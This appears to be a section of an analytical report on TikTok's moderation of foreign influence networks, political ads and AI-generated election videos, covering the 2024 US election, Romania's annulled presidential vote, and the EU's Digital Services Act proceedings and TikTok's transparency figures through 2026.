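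TikTok took more visible action against foreign networks. In early September it banned accounts that appeared in a report on Spamouflage, a Chinese influence operation, including one that belonged to a fake news outlet, as Bond (2024) reported for NPR. Jack Stubbs of the research firm Graphika described the operation as "high volume, low impact" and said an occasional post caught on.

Later that month TikTok removed accounts tied to the parent organisations of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik for covert influence operations (Hadero, 2024, *TikTok removes Russian state media accounts for 'covert influence operations'*). TikTok had already labelled the accounts as state media, kept them out of the For You feed and restricted them in the EU and Britain. Engadget's *TikTok removes Russian state-owned media accounts for 'covert influence'* noted that TikTok gave no examples of the accounts'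 covert activity. Around the same time, American intelligence officials said that Russia had generated more AI content about the election than any other foreign actor, but TikTok's announcement does not indicate that it banned these accounts for using AI.

### The October ad test

Global Witness tested TikTok's political-ad ban in Ireland and Britain before testing it in the United States. In September it submitted eight ads to TikTok, Facebook and YouTube, and published the results on 17 October. One ad claimed that voters had to pass an English test, and another called for a repeat of the attack on the US Capitol. The ads were text, with numbers and symbols replacing some letters to get past automated filters. Like the earlier tests, this one did not involve AI fakes.

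TikTok approved four of the eight ads. Oremus (2024) reported in The Washington Post that TikTok rejected the ads that named a candidate and approved those that did not, including some meant to keep people from voting. With so few ads, this could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the review relied heavily on politicians' names, which a voter-suppression ad can leave out.

TikTok replied that it had wrongly approved four ads "during the first stage of moderation" and that none had run. *Watchdog says TikTok approved ads with election misinformation* (Ortutay, 2024) explained that none ran because Global Witness withdrew them. TikTok might have caught them at a later stage, and Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy director, said that such tests cannot show how platforms treat ads once they are running. But the political ad that Global Witness had run in Ireland passed every stage.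 NBC News also found 52 politically themed ads from real advertisers on TikTok in September that appeared to break the ban.

Facebook approved one ad, which claimed that only people with a driving licence could vote. YouTube published none. It rejected four and paused the account until the researchers could prove their identity, which they declined to do. Ortutay reported that YouTube had approved the other four, while Oremus reported that it never reviewed them. Either way, the identification requirement blocked those four regardless of their content.

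TikTok had done worse before the 2022 midterm elections. For *Facebook and TikTok fail to block deceptive ads*, Global Witness and researchers at New York University submitted 20 ads in English and Spanish aimed at battleground states. TikTok approved 90% of them. It rejected only the claim that voters needed a COVID-19 vaccination, which Facebook accepted. YouTube rejected every ad and suspended the channel behind them.

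The fall from 90% to 50% probably reflects some improvement, particularly as the 2024 ads were disguised. However, the two tests used different ads, and the second used so few that one different decision would have changed the result by more than 12 percentage points. TikTok also had the simplest rule to apply, since it was the only one of the three companies that banned political ads outright.

### Videos still online after the vote

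In their 2026 paper *Improving Detection and Understanding the Effects of AI-Generated Videos*, Ruffin, Patel and colleagues examined the AI-generated election videos that remained on TikTok after the election. Between 23 December 2024 and 24 January 2025, they collected 3,293 videos using four searches: "AI Generated Election", "Kamala Harris AI", "Trump And Elon" and "Trump Biden AI". Three researchers divided up the videos, judged each by eye and classified 485 (14.7%) as synthetic.

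That percentage does not show how much of TikTok's election content was AI-generated. Three of the four searches included the word "AI" to find such videos, and all four concerned either AI or famous politicians and their allies. Including the word did not always produce a higher share: the search without it, "Trump And Elon", returned 17% synthetic videos, compared with 6% for "Kamala Harris AI". A more serious problem is that people passing off fakes as real have no reason to put "AI" in the caption, so the searches were better at finding jokes and openly artificial clips than deceptive ones. They also could not find videos that TikTok had already removed, and a cloned voice over genuine footage is hard to detect by eye.

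None of the videos had TikTok's "AI-generated" label. Ruffin and colleagues concluded that videos were labelled only when uploaders did it themselves, but TikTok had been reading Content Credentials since May 2024, so the files may have had no readable record of how they were made. Automatic labelling had missed hundreds of videos that human viewers could recognise as synthetic.

The researchers also judged that 351 of the 485 videos broke TikTok's rules on misinformation or AI-generated content, but this figure is less certain. They put 312 of them in one broad category, for falsely showing public figures "in certain contexts". They had separate codes for the main prohibited contexts, such as taking a political position, receiving an endorsement or being degraded, but used these for only two videos. TikTok allowed some AI depictions of politicians, so a narrower reading of its rules might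 have produced a much lower count.

### How much AI fakes mattered

Most of the experts who reviewed the campaign concluded that AI fakes had not played a large part in it. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) collected their assessments for PolitiFact in December. Paul Barrett of New York University said that people had not needed generative AI to mislead voters. Much of the viral misinformation about vote counts, postal ballots and voting machines consisted of written claims or genuine footage taken out of context. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University saw no large last-minute campaign to mislead people about polling places, and thought such misinformation unlikely to have decided the presidential race.

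The best-known AI deception of the campaign was a phone call that New Hampshire voters received in January, in a cloned version of Biden's voice. A magician had made the clone in 20 minutes for $1. Similar deceptions did not become a regular part of the campaign. Foreign operations also relied more on older methods than on AI. One Russian network hired an actor to accuse Harris of a hit-and-run that never happened, and the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center said in September that AI had not "revolutionized" such efforts.

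The AI images that spread often illustrated a story that was already popular. Images of pets in danger circulated after Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets. In a database of political deepfakes that Schiff helped to build, satire was the most common purpose, followed by damage to someone's reputation. Meta said in its report on the 2024 elections that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated. TikTok's share could have been higher or lower because its users and rules were different.

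In *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (2026), Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues studied when 231 deepfakes were posted on several platforms from May to December. Nearly two-thirds appeared on six days between 14 and 20 August, around the start of the Democratic convention on 19 August, and the number did not rise before the debates or election day. The researchers thought the pattern looked like opportunism rather than a coordinated campaign. Their sample came from fact-checkers, news alerts and an existing database, so it favours deepfakes that people noticed. The sampled deepfakes posted on 21 July, the day Biden withdrew, averaged 79.9 million views.

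None of this research measured whether fakes changed anyone's vote, and a large audience does not show that they did. The research also concentrated on fakes of recognisable people, which leaves out much of what researchers found on TikTok, such as the narrated videos that used AI to produce ordinary falsehoods cheaply and in bulk. A human narrator could have read the same scripts, but probably not for thousands of videos at a cost low enough to profit from small payments per view.

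Schiff partly credited the limited harm to safeguards, including detection, public-awareness work and bans. Meta and OpenAI said their tools had blocked hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates and other leading politicians. Tuquero also listed TikTok's automatic labels as a precaution, but there is little reason to think they contributed much. PolitiFact in March, NewsGuard in July and Ruffin and colleagues after the vote all examined AI-generated videos on TikTok, and none reported finding an automatic label.

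## Romania's annulled election and TikTok's record since

Romania held the first round of its presidential election on 24 November 2024. Călin Georgescu, an independent nationalist whom few had taken seriously, came first. TikTok, where many accounts had promoted him, soon came under suspicion, and on 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Most of the published evidence concerns fake accounts and hidden payments, and little of it concerns AI-generated content.

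### From the first round to the EU proceedings

TikTok had prepared for the vote much as it did elsewhere. On 22 October it met Romania's electoral authority and its communications regulator, ANCOM, and asked for a list of candidates so that it could classify their accounts as political. On 14 November it held a session for Romanian officials and police on disrupting covert influence operations. Its Romanian Election Centre received just over 1 million visits, about a quarter of the total for all its European campaigns in the second half of the year.

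Shortly after the first round, Romanian authorities sent the European Commission classified documents about large, bot-amplified disinformation campaigns on TikTok, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in Agerpres' *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026). Romanian intelligence documents declassified in early December also described payments to TikTok users who had promoted Georgescu.

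The Commission held a round table with TikTok, other platforms and Romanian authorities on 29 November, and TikTok answered questions in the European Parliament on 3 December. On 5 December the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data on election risks. According to European Interest's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on foreign interference acts*, the order covered national elections across the EU from 24 November 2024 to 31 March 2025.

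The court annulled the election the next day. DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* points out that the judges relied on Romanian electoral law. They did not rule on whether TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act, which is a matter for the Commission. On 17 December the Commission opened formal proceedings, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, cited "serious indications that foreign actors interfered" by using TikTok (Fortune, 2024). Romania voted again in May 2025 and elected Nicușor Dan.

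### What TikTok removed in Romania

In the four weeks up to and including the vote, TikTok removed 34 videos in Romania under its policy on edited media and AI-generated content, and 2,743 ads under its political-ad ban. TikTok also reported removing six covert influence operations aimed at Romanians during 2024, and described five of them.

| Month in 2024 | Accounts | Run from | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
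| September | 22 | Romania | Criticise the government |
| November | 78 | Romania | Promote Georgescu |
| November | 12 | Romania | Promote Mircea Geoană, another independent candidate |
| December | 27,217 | A seller of fake engagement | Promote Georgescu and the party AUR |
| December | 68 | Moldova | Promote Iurie Ciocan and the Social Democratic Party |

The network of 27,217 accounts made up more than 99% of those in the table. It posted comments in bulk, which can make a candidate look more popular than he is and requires no synthetic video. The operators may have used AI to write the comments, but those comments would not appear in TikTok's count of 34, which covers only videos.

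Accounts, ads and videos are different units, so the ratio of 27,217 to 34 doesn't measure the relative importance of fake engagement and AI. A single deepfake can reach millions of people, far more than thousands of fake accounts might. But Romanian users viewed the AI videos that TikTok removed only about 624,000 times in the whole half-year, so these figures show no sign that a removed fake reached a large part of the electorate.

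The figure of 34 is low compared with TikTok's other counts. TikTok removed 469 such videos around the French snap election. In Romania it removed 937 over the full six months, an average of about 140 every four weeks, so it apparently removed fewer during the campaign than at other times. It may have used narrower criteria for the election count, or found many of the videos only later.

TikTok listed its removal of the largest network under December, after the first round. Its detailed figures on fake engagement also begin on 5 December, the day before the annulment. Over the next ten days it blocked 4.4 million fake likes and removed about 93,000 fake accounts, but it gave no figure linking any of these accounts to the weeks before the vote. The figures show that TikTok could act on a large scale once governments were watching, but not how much manipulation it had stopped while Romanians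 were deciding how to vote.

Undisclosed promotion is the largest gap in the record. The 2,743 removals were of ads, and TikTok published no figure for videos that influencers were secretly paid to post. It said it removes such content when regulators provide evidence or credible information, so it partly depends on others to find the payments. The ad removals do suggest unusually many attempts to break the ban on political ads in Romania. *TikTok's Fifth Transparency Report* (Greer, 2025) gives a total of 36,740 political ads removed across 30 European countries in six months, and Romania accounted for about 7% of them.

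These removal counts don't measure how much TikTok missed. The 34 removals could cover every fake or only a few out of thousands. To find out, researchers would need to collect a random sample of videos during the campaign, before videos disappeared, then judge which broke the rules and check how many of those TikTok had acted on. Between June and December, TikTok approved four applications to use its research data for the Romanian election.

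Outside fact-checkers could have assessed only a tiny part of the Romanian election content that TikTok removed. TikTok took down more than 5,500 pieces for misinformation, harassment or hate speech between late October and 17 December. Lead Stories, its fact-checking partner for Romania, received about six election-related tasks, compared with 161 videos reviewed before the French vote.

### The investigation since December 2024

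The areas the Commission chose to investigate are better evidence about the role of AI than TikTok's removals, because the Commission also had the Romanian intelligence documents. SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) lists two: the risk that coordinated or automated accounts could manipulate TikTok's recommendations, and TikTok's policies on political ads and paid-for political content. Neither is specifically about AI-generated content, although either kind of campaign could include a synthetic video.

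TikTok answered that it had protected its platform through more than 150 elections, did not accept paid political ads and proactively removed content that broke its rules, Reuters reported. It also said it had classified every Romanian presidential candidate's account as political, which stopped those accounts from advertising or earning money. This is a reasonable defence of how it treated the candidates' own accounts, but it does not address the suspicion that other people were paid to promote a candidate, or that fake accounts pushed his videos into more feeds.

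Before the rerun, TikTok added staff, opened a control centre and took part in a stress test that ANCOM organised in March 2025. Views of TikTok's Romanian Election Centre doubled to more than 2 million. The Commission said that its proceedings had led TikTok to improve how it detected and labelled political accounts.

In January 2026 von der Leyen told two Romanian members of the European Parliament, Dan Barna and Vlad Voiculescu, that the Commission was still "collecting facts and data", according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). The two MEPs called the pace "unacceptably slow", and Barna argued that findings after an election come too late to undo the effects of disinformation. A week later Regnier described TikTok as "extremely cooperative" in Reuters' *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU’s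 probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says* (2026), though a company can hand over everything requested and still have failed to manage the risk.

Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the European Parliament's special committee on the European Democracy Shield, said the Commission must publish the results of its investigations into the platforms (Digi24, *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor*, September 2026). Without them, voters cannot judge whether TikTok, the Romanian authorities or both failed.

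By 8 October 2026 the Commission had still not reached a decision. Regnier told Romanian journalists that it was requesting considerable evidence from TikTok and that the case now also took other European elections into account. He added that TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The wider scope could show whether Romania was an exception, but it also gives the Commission a reason to keep the case open, and the law sets no deadline.

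The pace is not unusual for a case against TikTok. On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that the For You feed breached the Digital Services Act by drawing users into "rabbit holes" of similar videos (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). That finding, which concerns mental health, came more than two and a half years into a separate investigation opened in February 2024. Another part of the same investigation, on advertising transparency, ended with binding commitments in December 2025, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. In the same area, German researchers had found TikTok's ad library almost unusable.

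### AI removals and labels across the EU

From July to December 2024, TikTok removed 50,806 videos in the EU under its policy on edited media and AI-generated content. Those videos had 404.7 million views, an average of about 8,000 each. Like TikTok's French count, these figures cover all subjects, not only elections.

That average varies widely between countries. France accounted for 312 million of the views, more than three-quarters, but only 17% of the removed videos. Without France, the average falls to about 2,200. In Greece, TikTok removed 8,742 videos with a total of 146,000 views, an average of fewer than 17 each. A few popular videos could account for most of the French total, so 8,000 views is not a reliable estimate of a typical removed fake's audience.

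The national averages are also uncertain because, according to its note on method, TikTok bases the view counts on "the approximate location of the user", which could mean the person watching or the person who posted. If it means the viewer, some of the French views may belong to videos posted and removed elsewhere, so dividing one country's views by its removals would mix different sets of videos. That reading also makes the Maltese figure hard to explain, because 5.8 million views would be about ten for every resident. If it means the person who posted, the French total could include viewers anywhere in the world. The average for the whole EU is safer than the national ones, but it is rough on either reading.

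There were more than 180 labels, counting both creator labels and automatic ones, for every video removed. Most AI videos break no rule, so this ratio is not a sign of leniency. Creators supplied 88% of the labels in Romania, compared with 68% across the EU, so Romanian viewers depended even more than other Europeans on creators to disclose AI use honestly.

### Fewer removals and more labels in 2025

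The pattern changed in the first half of 2025. The table's figures cover 30 European countries (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and are slightly higher than those for the EU alone. The later figures come from *TikTok's Sixth Disinformation Code Transparency Report* (Greer, 2025).

| Measure | July–December 2024 | January–June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed under the AI policy | 51,618 | Under 25,000 | −53% |
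| Views of those videos | 404.9 million | About 215 million, calculated from the change | −47% |
| Creator labels | 6.4 million | Over 8.7 million | +36% |
| Automatic labels | 3.0 million | About 5.5 million | +81% |

Greer presented this under the heading "clearer labels, fewer takedowns", and credited wider use of Content Credentials and a new visible watermark with making labelling more consistent. More labelling could reduce removals if TikTok had been removing many videos mainly because viewers might think they were real. But it should have had much less effect on the fakes that TikTok prohibited even when labelled.

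The growth in automatic labels is also weaker evidence than it looks. The watermark applied to AI content made with TikTok's own camera, and TikTok could label more of this content without getting better at recognising deepfakes made elsewhere and uploaded without a record of their origin. Researchers kept finding unlabelled videos of that kind in 2024.

Weaker enforcement could also explain the drop in removals, especially if people were posting more AI content overall, as the rise in labels suggests. Average views per removed video rose by about 13%, to roughly 8,800, so there is no sign that TikTok was catching them earlier. However, a few popular videos could have caused that rise, just as they may have caused the French total.

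Other figures are evidence against a general decline in enforcement. Fact-checkers reviewed about 13,000 videos, more than twice as many as in the previous half-year, and removals after their assessments rose by 80%. TikTok also removed 90% of the content that broke its civic and election rules before anyone saw it, up 15 percentage points. That share excludes content TikTok didn't find. TikTok may have strengthened its work on misinformation while detecting fewer AI fakes, or moderators may have removed some fakes under misinformation rules and left them out of the AI count.

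New rules cannot have caused the fall, because the May 2024 rules stayed in force until September 2025, and Greer said that the counting method had not changed. The figures are consistent with TikTok's explanation but do not establish it. An estimate of how many prohibited AI videos remained on the app in each period would test that explanation better than another count of removals.

### Advertising rules and the American app

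TikTok tightened its advertising rules in August 2025, adding a specific policy on election misinformation in ads. In the second half of that year, it removed 2,209 ads in the 30 countries under this and four related policies, which cover health, the environment, public safety and other misinformation. TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026) gives these figures and also how often people had seen the ads, which was missing from its Romanian and French election figures. The removed ads had 1.16 million impressions in total, or about 520 each.

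The averages again varied widely. The 19 ads removed in Romania had a total of about 2,600 impressions, while 49 in Hungary had 189,000. All of these ads had passed TikTok's first review. The count excludes ads removed under the political-ad ban, which TikTok reports separately, and many of the 2,209 may have been unrelated to elections. Even so, the published impressions help readers see whether TikTok removed ads before or after many people had seen them.

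These reports cover only Europe, and since January 2026 a different company has run TikTok in the United States. Under the deal that ended the threat of a ban, ByteDance kept just under 20% of a new joint venture, and Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX took 15% each. The joint venture took over content moderation decisions for American users, so TikTok's European figures don't show how well it moderated the app during the November 2026 midterm elections.
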